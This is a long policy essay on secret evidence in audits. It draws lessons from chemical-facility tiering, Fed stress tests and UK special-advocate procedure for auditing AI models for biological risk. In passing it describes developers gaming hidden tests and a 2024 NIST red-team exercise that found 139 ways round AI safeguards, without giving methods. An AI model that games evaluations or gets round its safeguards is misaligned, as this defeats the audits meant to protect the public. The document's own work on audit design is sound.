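From 2007 until July 2023, US chemical companies had to obey security decisions that they couldn't fully check. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which lapsed that month, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided which facilities were at high risk from terrorists. A facility that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it through a DHS website. DHS then calculated a risk score and placed each high-risk facility in one of four tiers, with tier 1 for the highest risk. These facilities had to write a security plan, get it approved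 and admit inspectors. By January 2013, DHS had reviewed about 40,000 facilities and assigned about 3,500 of them to a final tier, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Companies knew which chemicals they had to report and in what quantities, but not the scores that separated one tier from the next, which DHS had classified. DHS may have done so because an operator that knew the cut-off could move just enough stock to get under it, and a terrorist who knew the method could work out which plants would do the most damage if attacked.

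For companies that believed their tier no longer reflected their actual risk, CFATS Knowledge Center (2010), a DHS help page, cited a rule that let a facility request a consultation after changing its site, its processes or the quantities it held. The rule would help an operator that had got rid of half its chlorine, but not obviously one that had changed nothing and suspected DHS of a miscalculation.

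DHS had miscalculated because one of its models, which estimated what would happen if attackers released a chemical at the facility, contained incorrect data. According to GAO, contracting officials who ran the model told the programme's managers about the error in February 2011, though some accounts place the discovery in 2010. DHS adjusted the model in June 2011 and lowered the tier of about 250 facilities. It later removed about 100 of these from the programme, so some companies may have paid for security measures they never needed.

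*More on CFATS Re-Tiering Letters* (2011), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, recounts rumours that DHS had sent letters to some 400 facilities about errors in its model. DHS confirmed the change only afterwards, by updating its website in early July.

Other faults emerged over the next two years. In October 2012, officials said the model had left out population density for about 150 facilities outside the continental United States, including some in Alaska and Hawaii, though they eventually expected no tiers to change. GAO found that DHS treated every facility as equally vulnerable to attack, regardless of location or guards. DHS was also using five-year-old threat data, and its officials didn't know this until GAO told them. In late 2013, a panel of experts that DHS commissioned found an error that made the model treat crowded areas as less threatened than sparsely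 populated ones.

DHS eventually rebuilt the method and tried it on 8,000 new submissions. Chemical Facility Security News (2017) reported from a DHS presentation that 51% of the facilities moved from one tier to another, 5% entered the tiers, 5% left them and 35% stayed in the same tier (the presentation did not account for the other 4%). The old tiers can't have been very reliable if a better method changed most of them, although not every move corrected an old mistake, because DHS had also changed what it measured.

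### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

The Federal Reserve published the results of its bank stress tests but long withheld the full details of its models, mainly because banks might exploit them. Every year the Fed estimates how much money large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. It uses the estimates to help set each bank's capital requirement, the cushion of its own funds that a bank must keep to absorb losses. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, compared complete openness to giving out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

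The banks wanted to know how the Fed arrived at requirements that cost them money. In December 2024, several industry groups sued, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association. In a joint statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they said the Fed was violating due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The Fed had said that month that it would revise its stress test.

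In May 2025 both sides asked the court to pause the case, telling the judge that the Fed was addressing the groups' concerns, according to Law360's *Bank Policy Institute et al v. Board of Governors*. Better Markets' *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the Fed agreed to disclose its models and seek comment on its scenarios and future model changes. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that this would make the test easier to game and give people a false sense of security.

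The Fed's board voted 6–1 on 24 October 2025 for proposed changes to its bank stress test. The Fed would publish its model documentation and scenarios every year and invite comment on material changes to the models (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A separate proposal covered the scenarios for the 2026 test (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, emphasised in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the commitment extended to every model that determines a bank's hypothetical losses and revenues. Another governor, Miran (2025), gave the main argument against secrecy in a statement with the same title, saying that the test had been obscure since it began and had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure and public comment bring.

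The board kept banks' existing stress capital buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final changes on 30 September 2026, again by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

According to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the final rules largely match the proposals. The public can comment each year on the scenarios and on major model changes. From 2028, the Fed will average a bank's two most recent results when it sets the bank's capital buffer. The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. The bank groups welcomed the rules, but Barr, who cast the only vote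 against them, warned that they would significantly weaken the test.

### The price of a hidden method

Chemical companies and banks both had to act on results that they couldn't recalculate. The chemical programme is the better evidence that secrecy lets mistakes persist, because DHS admitted the error and corrected it. In GAO's account, the people who noticed the faults worked for the government or ran the model for it. If a chemical company had been able to compare DHS's data with what it knew about its own chemicals, it might have caught the first error earlier, and it would have had a strong reason to try.

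The banks' complaint is harder to judge, because the groups that alleged flaws in the Fed's models also stood to gain from lower capital requirements. Barr (2025) says in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed presented changes to its revenue model as largely offsetting this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. An outsider can't easily tell how far the new models correct mistakes rather than give the banks what they wanted.

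Defenders of secrecy can reply that companies tend to report only the errors that hurt them. Barr expects banks to object to the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and to ignore the parts that underestimate their risks. If the Fed keeps responding to such comments, the test will get steadily easier. DHS would have faced the same bias. A company placed in too high a tier had good reason to complain, but one whose model left out the surrounding population would probably have seen a lower risk score and kept quiet. An AI developer would likewise dispute a question its model was wrongly marked as failing, but not one it was wrongly marked as passing. Showing developers the evidence would therefore correct mostly the errors that hurt them, and an auditor would still need someone else to look for the rest.

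Barr also says banks could use the published details to buy riskier assets where the Fed's model underestimates the risk, rearrange their balance sheets to look safer for the test, or take out temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. They might also neglect their own risk management and follow the Fed's models, which would leave the whole system with the same blind spots. Similarly, if all AI developers could see an auditor's pathogen questions, they might build filters around those questions and stop looking for other dangers.

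Barr's other objection is that the Fed can't "un-disclose" a model if publication turns out badly, at least until it changes the model substantially. An auditor that withholds evidence can still release it later. This argument for withholding is strongest for dangerous knowledge, which can't be replaced with a new secret once it is out. It is weaker for a hidden test because the auditor can write new questions, although good ones require scarce experts and may take months.

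Another argument for withholding is that open methods become outdated. In an earlier statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr recalls that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large US mortgage companies, spent more than five years taking its stress-test models through public comment and then never updated them. The models missed the risks building up before the financial crisis. AI tests go out of date much faster, so a similar procedure would be useless for them. But the delay came from formal public rule-making, which an auditor could avoid by showing its method to one developer in confidence.

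CFATS also offers some support for withholding, because DHS improved its method without making it public. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that DHS had strengthened its process for identifying and tiering high-risk facilities since 2013, partly by adding a quality check on the information that facilities reported. The new method drew on the expert review that DHS had commissioned, and by February 2018 DHS had used it to assess 29,195 facilities, including all 26,828 previously assessed, according to HSToday's *GAO DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*. This suggests that review by outside experts with access can replace much of public criticism. But this process took nearly five years from GAO's 2013 report, longer than most AI models stay in use.

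Barr wanted to keep the stress test flexible and hard to predict, so he proposed that the Fed stop using it to set capital requirements (Bloomberg Government, *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test*, 2025). According to Banking Dive, he accepted that capital levels might then reflect each bank's risks less closely, and suggested individual requirements to compensate. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute replied that his plan would abandon the Fed's progress towards transparency. After the final vote, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, made a similar case to Barr's, arguing that the Fed should use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

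AI auditors could make the same separation. They could use a hidden test to choose which models to examine more closely, then base any rejection on evidence they can show the developer. This would work for many biological and cyber findings, where auditors can write new questions for the second stage and retire them after the developer has seen them. It wouldn't work when the only evidence against a model is classified.

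## The case for a summary and a cleared representative

Courts also handle classified evidence when a government acts against someone based on intelligence it won't reveal. As a compromise, several legal systems give the person a gist of the case, and some of them also have a cleared representative examine the secret evidence on the person's behalf. Judges have explained how much a gist must contain, and lawyers who act as representatives have publicly described what goes wrong. An AI audit could use a similar arrangement, with some changes.

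### How much the gist must contain

The most detailed reasoning comes from the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), which lawyers call AF (No 3). The case concerned three men under control orders, which let a minister restrict the liberty of anyone she had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The government told AF, one of the three, that he had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people it named were innocent, and both sides agreed that the evidence he had seen didn't justify the order. The substance of the case against him was in closed material, which the judge could read but he couldn't.

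The Lords held that a person facing such an order must learn enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the lawyer who represents him in the secret part of the case. The government may still withhold the details and sources of its evidence. But the hearing is unfair if the government discloses only general assertions and its case rests wholly or decisively on secret evidence, however strong that evidence is.

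The Lords took this rule from a European Court of Human Rights ruling, made four months earlier, on a group of detained terrorism suspects. The European court gave the example of an allegation that a suspect had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. A suspect who knows that much can offer an alibi or another reason for being there, without learning who reported him. By contrast, the government had told AE, another of the three men in the Lords case, that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain. It gave him no dates or places, so he could only deny the allegations.

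Lord Justice Sedley, who had dissented when the case was in a lower court, defended giving a gist even to someone whose secret file looks damning. He said it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side, and that ten minutes of well-informed questioning can discredit evidence that looks conclusive. Lord Phillips, who presided in the Lords, thought some secret evidence was so strong that nothing the suspect said could remove a reasonable suspicion. But he accepted that judges can't reliably tell those cases from ones with an innocent explanation, and that people resent a decision they had no chance to influence.

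A government that won't provide the gist has to stop relying on the evidence, and if the evidence was crucial, it loses the order. In an earlier case about the same kind of order, Baroness Hale expected this choice to produce more openness, because authorities in other countries had found, when pushed, that they could disclose more than they first thought. Lord Hoffmann objected in the same case that the minister would have to reveal dangerous information or risk losing an order she thought necessary to protect the public. Mr Justice Mitting ruled in favour of the third man, AN, at an earlier stage, but with disquiet, because he expected the same requirement to defeat many other orders based on reasonable suspicion.

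EU law has a similar rule. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the UK had refused to admit a French citizen on grounds of public security. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reproduced by the immigration-law site EIN, a state may withhold some of its grounds only as far as is strictly necessary, and it must disclose the essence of its reasons. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* explains that the state must also prove that fuller disclosure would compromise its security, and that the national court must have the power to examine all the evidence. According to Judging the Charter, a resource on the EU's charter of rights, the court reasoned that protecting state security can't go so far as to deny a person the right to be heard. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal held that the need for secrecy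 could affect how officials conveyed the essence but couldn't justify withholding it (*ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), summarised by WLR Daily).

Both European rules separate an accusation from the evidence behind it. That works well when the evidence is secret because of its source, such as an informer or an intercepted call. It works less well when the accusation itself is secret, as when a government tester fails a model for explaining a classified step in making a weapon. A summary that is safe to disclose might then be too vague for the developer to answer.

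American courts have been more willing to let the government withhold even the gist. *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2014, is the closest of these cases to an AI audit because it involved a company. Ralls had bought several companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, examined the deal, and the president then prohibited it. Ralls had met officials and given them evidence, but the court found that this wasn't enough because Ralls never had the chance to tailor its evidence to the officials' concerns, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) explains.

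The court therefore required the government to tell an affected company what action it will take, show it the evidence and let it rebut that evidence, according to another firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2014). But the right of access covered only unclassified evidence, some of which the government later produced (vLex, *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*). JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, calls the ruling narrow both because of this limit and because Ralls had already completed its purchase, which gave it a property right to defend. Most foreign buyers notify the committee before they close a deal.

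Lawsuits over the US No Fly List raised the question of what the government must disclose when the important evidence is classified. The list bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States if the government reasonably suspects that they pose a threat of terrorism. Until 2015, a traveller who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. Several courts found that this breached the constitutional right to due process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016). In one lawsuit, a judge ordered the government to give its reasons. In October 2014 the government told seven of the 13 plaintiffs that they weren't on the list and sent the other six unclassified summaries, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented them.

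The government then adopted a new procedure that lets a traveller who couldn't board a flight ask for a review. If the traveller is on the list, the government tells them by letter. If they want to know more, it sends a second letter that names the criterion they met and may include an unclassified summary of the reasons. The traveller can reply with evidence. The centre that compiles the list then recommends an outcome, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which the traveller can challenge in court.

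Four of the plaintiffs appealed against the new procedure. In *Kashem v. Barr*, Judge Fisher (2019) held that the government may withhold a reason only if the reason is classified and truly implicates national security, and no reasonable measure could reduce the unfairness. Such measures include providing an unclassified summary or disclosing the reason to a lawyer with a security clearance. A court should require the government to explain what it withheld and why no less drastic measure would do. If evidence is unclassified, the government must generally disclose the evidence itself, not just a summary.

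The plaintiffs still lost. One of them had learned only that the government had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010. The judges read the secret file and decided the government couldn't safely tell him more, even in summary. The other three had received fuller letters, and the judges thought further disclosure wouldn't have helped them get off the list. The House of Lords had rejected this reasoning, because under its rule the strength of the secret evidence can't make up for a missing gist. A British court would probably have found the Yemen letter too general.

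### The work of a special advocate

In the UK, the cleared representative is a special advocate, a barrister with a high-level security clearance. The Lords described a similar Canadian procedure as the model. Special advocates first worked on deportation cases and later on control orders. Since 2013 they have also taken part in ordinary civil claims against the government that involve secret evidence.

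Before a law officer such as the Attorney General appoints the advocate, officials carry out a "taint check" to assess whether the barrister might accidentally reveal something from earlier secret cases when meeting the new client. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the system for the government, thought the check need not be automatic. But the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024) requires it for every appointment, even for barristers who have never done the job.

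The advocate then meets the client and the client's ordinary lawyers, who handle the open part of the case, to hear the client's side. Neither the client nor the advocate knows yet what the secret evidence contains, so they have to guess which facts will matter.

Once the advocate has read the closed material, they need permission to consult the client again. The court rules require the advocate to ask the court, though since 2016 advocates have been able to send a proposed message straight to the government's lawyers, who can approve it themselves. Officials check every proposed message for secrets. The client can still write to the advocate through the ordinary lawyers, but without permission the advocate can only acknowledge the letter.

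The advocate's next job is to get more of the evidence to the client. As a 2009 practice note in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* describes, the advocate considers whether the case needs further documents or a gist, discusses the problems with the government's counsel, and makes submissions to the court. At the closed hearing, the advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues the client's case, while the client and the ordinary lawyers stay outside. The judge may write two judgments, one public and one secret.

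Ouseley had heard several of these cases as a judge before he reviewed the system. In one, he wrote that special advocates can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, how much it matters, and whether it has an innocent explanation. But without the client's help, they can't contradict the essential features of the case, or suggest explanations they haven't thought of or can't support. When AF's case went back to a trial judge in 2008, the judge found that AF's special advocates had done everything they reasonably could, but that their work had been ineffective because AF couldn't instruct them.

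The advocates have complained about the system for years. In 2021, 33 of them made a joint submission to Ouseley's review. Between them they had worked on every case under the 2013 law, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). One of the 33 describes there how hard it is to speak publicly at all. They asked for clearance to publish on 8 June and got it on 24 June, six days before the review stopped taking evidence. That December, the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) complained that the government had not answered the advocates' detailed criticisms or honoured earlier commitments.

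The UK Government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (Ouseley, November 2022) concluded that the procedure was meeting its objectives and that most of the fears about it had not come true, but made 20 recommendations. The government still hadn't replied by April 2024, when 25 advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024).

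The Ministry of Justice replied in May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election, as the Law Gazette noted. It defended the procedure, saying that many claims against the government could not go ahead without it. It agreed to write the direct route for messages into the court rules, recognise a confidential channel between advocates and clients, and let advocates file their own secret written arguments. It also promised an office in Belfast and a searchable database of secret judgments, because advocates had been relying on colleagues' memories to find relevant precedents. But it refused to let advocates take part in settlement talks, saying that these rarely touch on the secret evidence and usually happen in places unsuitable for discussing it. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), himself a special advocate, described his reaction as "profound disappointment" and objected that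 the government had rejected some important recommendations.

Much of this dispute is about offices, training and paperwork, which a better-run system could fix. Ouseley's favourable overall view also deserves some weight, since he had seen the closed hearings as a judge. But apart from the judges, the advocates are the only people outside government who have seen the hearings at first hand, and most of them stopped taking new cases.

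### Restricted information in nuclear and aviation cases

US safety regulators use a looser arrangement, in which a party's own lawyer or expert can read the restricted material and keep working with that party. In a nuclear licensing hearing, for example, local residents or a campaign group may need restricted information to argue that a plant's application is inadequate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual procedure gives these challengers ten days from the hearing notice to ask for it. They must explain how the licence could harm them and why the public versions of the documents aren't enough. The Commission's staff then decide whether the challengers probably have a sufficient stake to take part, and whether they need the information. If the staff refuse, the challengers can ask an administrative judge to overrule them.

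Section 73.2 of the Commission's security rules adds two conditions to the usual background check for information about a plant's defences. The information must be necessary for a specific argument, and the reader must have the knowledge, skill, training or education to use it. A group therefore can't send a trusted lawyer to read a document that only an engineer could understand.

Section 525(d) of the Homeland Security appropriations act for 2007 sets a similar test for access to Sensitive Security Information in aviation, such as passenger screening procedures. A party to a civil case in a federal district court must show that it has a substantial need for the information in preparing its case and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The party or its lawyer can then see the information under a protective order from the judge, unless the government shows that access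 would risk harm to the nation because of something in the person's background check or the sensitivity of the information.

The nuclear and aviation rules let a party combine the secret evidence with its own expertise far better than the special advocate system does. But they rely on every reader to keep the evidence secret, and readers sometimes don't. Fisher cites a military contract dispute in which the government disclosed secrets to a small number of lawyers and some of the secrets leaked. The information covered by the nuclear and aviation rules is also less sensitive than the evidence in terrorism cases, since most of it is unclassified. An auditor could reasonably use an arrangement like the nuclear and aviation rules for a safeguard flaw, and one like the special advocate system for a finding that draws on classified weapons research.

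### A cleared representative for an AI audit

The training-camp example suggests that a gist in an AI audit should be specific enough for the developer to recognise a good answer to the finding, if it has one. A statement that the model gives unacceptable help with biological weapons is as vague as AE's "jihadi pedigree". A useful gist would name the model version, the test dates, the tools and safeguards in use, the general kind of task and the threshold the model crossed. The list of nuclear risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic was a gist of a sort, but it described conversations to watch for, not what the company's model had done wrong.

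The auditor and the developer would also have to agree on a representative. One of the developer's engineers would be best at spotting technical mistakes, but an engineer who has read a hidden test may let it influence later safety training. Clearing an engineer makes more sense when the secret is dangerous knowledge, because the auditor then mainly needs to be sure that it won't spread. Even then, the developer may press the engineer to say what was in the file.

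An outside lawyer would be more independent. Lawyers already handle secret evidence under court orders, and they can lose the right to practise if they leak it. A lawyer could check that the auditor applied its own standard and disclosed as much as it safely could, but would rarely notice a technical error, such as an answer key that confuses two strains of a virus.

In one respect, a cleared representative suits an AI audit better than a terrorism case, because the representative has less need to consult the client. AF was best placed to explain why he knew the people the government named, whereas a virologist or other competent expert doesn't need to talk to the developer to tell whether an answer the auditor marked as correct is in fact correct.

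Suitable scientists are scarce, though, and many of them already work for auditors or for rival developers. As a precaution modelled on the UK's taint check, the auditor could check before an appointment which other hidden tests the scientist has seen, and the developer could check who else employs them. The best arrangement is probably a team of one lawyer and one or two scientists, drawn from a standing panel whose members already hold clearances. The No Fly List plaintiffs asked for disclosure to a cleared lawyer, and the court refused partly because nothing in the record showed that they had one. AI companies would also have less time to find someone. AF's case took three years, from the control order in May 2006 to the Lords' ruling in June 2009, and most AI models would be out of use after that long.

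After seeing the evidence, the representative will often need to ask the developer something, but the UK system allows representatives almost no contact with the people they represent at that stage. Some questions reveal much more than others, as these examples show.

| Question for the developer | What the answer could reveal about the audit | What the question gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version served the auditor's account on these dates? | The auditor tested an outdated version | Almost nothing |
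| Were the output filters switched on for that account? | The test left out a protection that ordinary users would face | Almost nothing |
| Could the model search the web during the test? | The model found the answers online and didn't know them itself | A little about how the auditor ran the test |
| Did the training data include this article? | The model was repeating a public source | Where a test question came from |
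| Does the model still explain this step if the wording changes? | The result depends on one odd prompt | The dangerous step itself |

The representative could send questions like the first two freely, but someone would have to screen the rest. If the auditor did the screening, it would learn the developer's line of argument and could block awkward questions, so a neutral security officer would be a better choice. At the end, the representative could give the developer one of a few fixed answers: that the evidence supports the finding, that it doesn't, or that the matter depends on a fact the developer must supply. Fixed answers reveal very little, but the developer has to trust them.

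A representative may still miss a mistake that only the developer's engineers would recognise. Suppose the transcripts show a model answering dangerous questions and never refusing. This would look like a failed safeguard to a virologist, but an engineer might recognise from the style of the answers that a fault had sent the auditor's requests to an internal version of the model with no refusal training. The virologist wouldn't know to ask about that, just as Ouseley's special advocates couldn't suggest explanations that hadn't occurred to them.

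The developer can reduce this risk by briefing the representative at length beforehand, while they can still talk freely. The briefing could list every fault that has distorted a test of the developer's models and the signs of each. Records of the test would also help, but the developer may have none if it has promised not to keep the auditor's questions and the model's answers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. In that case, a neutral party would have to keep a copy for the representative.

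A company also has a weaker claim to these protections than a person under a control order. Lord Phillips limited his rule to people facing consequences as severe as those a control order normally brings. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance wasn't automatically entitled to a gist. In *Kiani v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), another employment dispute, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the EU ruling in ZZ had changed this. In the US, Ralls could rely on a property right because it had already bought the wind farms. A developer that submits a model for testing before release looks more like the usual foreign buyer, who seeks approval before buying. Constitutional due process also binds only governments, so a private auditor's duties to the developer come from their contract.

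Providing a gist is fairer to the company, and it also helps prevent mistaken rejections, which mislead regulators, customers and other researchers about what the model can do. Sedley's warning about one-sided evidence applies even when the affected party has little to lose.

British judges can make the government choose between providing a gist and dropping the evidence. Nobody has that power in a voluntary AI audit, though an auditor could commit to the same choice. That commitment would be risky for the most dangerous findings. When a control order fails, one suspect regains his freedom and the police can still watch him. If an auditor drops a sound finding because it can't safely summarise it, the model may reach millions of users within days, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back. A rule closer to the American one would be safer in such cases. The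 auditor could withhold the gist, but the rejection would stand only if a second cleared team, not chosen by the auditor, repeated the test and got the same result.

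## The case for publishing unless a specific harm is shown

A gist and a cleared representative help the developer but leave the public uninformed. On the fourth view, the auditor should publish its findings, methods and evidence by default. Anyone who wants a passage withheld must show that publishing it would cause a specific harm, and the auditor publishes the rest. A group of AI evaluators and a Canadian government institute both favour openness by default, though neither goes quite this far. Outside AI, the best-known test of the idea is a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over whether two scientific journals should print full accounts of experiments with bird flu.

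### Why outsiders should see the evidence

A model that helps someone make a weapon endangers people who have never used the model. They aren't party to the contract between the auditor and the developer, and they can't object to a release if they don't know that the model failed. Some could act on a finding. After reading that a model gives good advice on growing viruses, a company that makes DNA to order could screen its orders more strictly, and a government could ask the developer what it had done about the problem.

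Publication also exposes weak audits. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people haven't figured out how to effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI. If she is right, many audits contain mistakes, and a cleared team of two or three people will miss some of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more detailed public reports would let a range of experts suggest better methods. Even basic facts about an audit can change how much a reader trusts it. For example, SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra.

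Outsiders can also look for conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. It links to METR's own published disclosures as the source.

A private report also leaves other developers unaware of a flaw their systems may share. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a possible case. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Company representatives attended, so the tested companies could learn from the results, but the institute never published its report. People familiar with the matter said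 officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The institute declined to comment.

Some of those 139 methods may have been too dangerous to publish. But the exercise also showed that some risk categories in the institute's testing framework were too vague to use, and publishing that finding would have helped other testers without helping attackers. If officials had needed to name a harm before withholding the report, they would probably have had to release at least that part.

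Advocates of openness put the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold a passage, because an outsider can't show that it is harmless without reading it. A useful claim of harm would identify the passage, explain what a reader could do with it that they couldn't do already, and estimate how long the danger will last. For a jailbreak, the developer might say that the prompts still work on the live model and that it expects to finish a fix in three weeks. Citing only "security" wouldn't be enough, because nobody could check the claim or tell when it had expired.

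### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that evaluate AI or study how to do it. Its standard, AEF-1, sets out minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it publish answers to a checklist about their access, independence and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it.

SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. Its reports give the results, how long it had access to the model, whether any shortage of access or time affected its judgement of the risk, and whether the developer paid for the work. SecureBio accepts no payment that depends on the outcome. It may withhold infohazardous material and protected intellectual property, but a developer may not remove results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding.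 If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether this affects its conclusions.

The rule about unfavourable findings matters because in safety audits the findings that embarrass the developer are often also the dangerous ones. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen, its developer has a good reason to remove the explanation from the report, but may also want to avoid embarrassment by removing the conclusion that the model failed. Under the rule, the report can omit the explanation but must still include the failure. Apollo's terms with OpenAI make the same distinction.

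The Forum asked for similar protections in a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the companies, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest.
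- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive them.
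- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Under the third condition, evaluators could publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company could ask for cuts only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, not to avoid embarrassment. The time limit would stop the company from delaying a report indefinitely, but the letter doesn't require anyone to restore a redacted passage once the danger has passed.

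This still falls short of requiring a specific harm. A company could meet the letter's terms by citing "public safety" without explaining what a reader might do with the passage. Intellectual property is also a commercial interest, and companies had already raised it when negotiating over evaluators' right to publish. Even so, the list would have helped readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the assessment's analysis of what might slow AI research down. With the list, outsiders could at least have asked which of the five interests that analysis threatened.

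Bak-Coleman's main criticism concerns independence. AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. It doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also argues that an evaluator who hopes for future access has a reason to be kind. NPR reports that METR has disclosed a similar incentive to stay on cordial terms with companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. An evaluator in that position might agree too easily to a redaction, which is a good argument for making companies justify each one in terms outsiders can assess.

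### What to publish from a biological finding

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives government advice on the same problem. UK AISI describes this guidance as a case for maximum transparency. At a minimum, the guidance asks evaluators to state the evaluation's purpose and methods, the model and settings they tested, the uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

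Evaluators should think carefully about withholding datasets with dangerous contents, attack methods that would help a malicious user, and test questions that could end up in training data. They can instead describe how they built and checked a dataset, and perhaps write artificial examples. Under the guidance, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under controls, and the developer may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve the model.

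The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default, but its threshold for withholding information is low. It says evaluators should not publish any feature of a test that "could assist malicious actors", which might cover almost any useful description of how to get a dangerous answer out of a model. Someone who wanted a specific harm shown before withholding a passage would also ask how much it would help those actors and whether they could find the same information elsewhere.

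Two other schemes deal specifically with biology. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, which grade details by how hazardous they would be to share. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories for the reports that developers publish about their own chemical and biological tests. The checklist exists because many reports give outsiders too little information to judge whether a test was any good. It covers the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, how the model and human experts scored, and how the developer interpreted the results.

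Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 hidden questions about problems in a virology laboratory and sets a limit of 70 correct answers. The model answers 83 correctly. The margin of error runs from about 74% to 89%, so even the low end is over the limit, and the auditor rejects the model. The four approaches would treat that finding roughly as follows.

| Approach | What the public would learn | What the public would not see |
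|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The score, the tools and settings, the model's configuration, the length of access, and any funding or conflicts | The questions and other hazardous material, with a note on whether the cuts affect the conclusion |
| Guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute | The purpose of the test, the scoring method, the score with its margin of error, and how the auditor wrote and checked the questions | The questions and answers, and any part of the method that could help an attacker |
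| Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers | The verdict and the less hazardous details | The more hazardous details, which would go only to narrower audiences |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | The number and format of the questions, a safe example, the conditions of the test, and how virologists did on the same questions | Questions and answers too dangerous to print |

The human experts' score would probably do the most to change a reader's mind. If virologists averaged 40% on the same questions, a model that scored 83% would provide expertise that most laboratories can't, but if they averaged 95%, the questions may just cover standard training. A developer contesting the rejection would also want to see the experts' score, and publishing it wouldn't teach anyone how to grow a virus.

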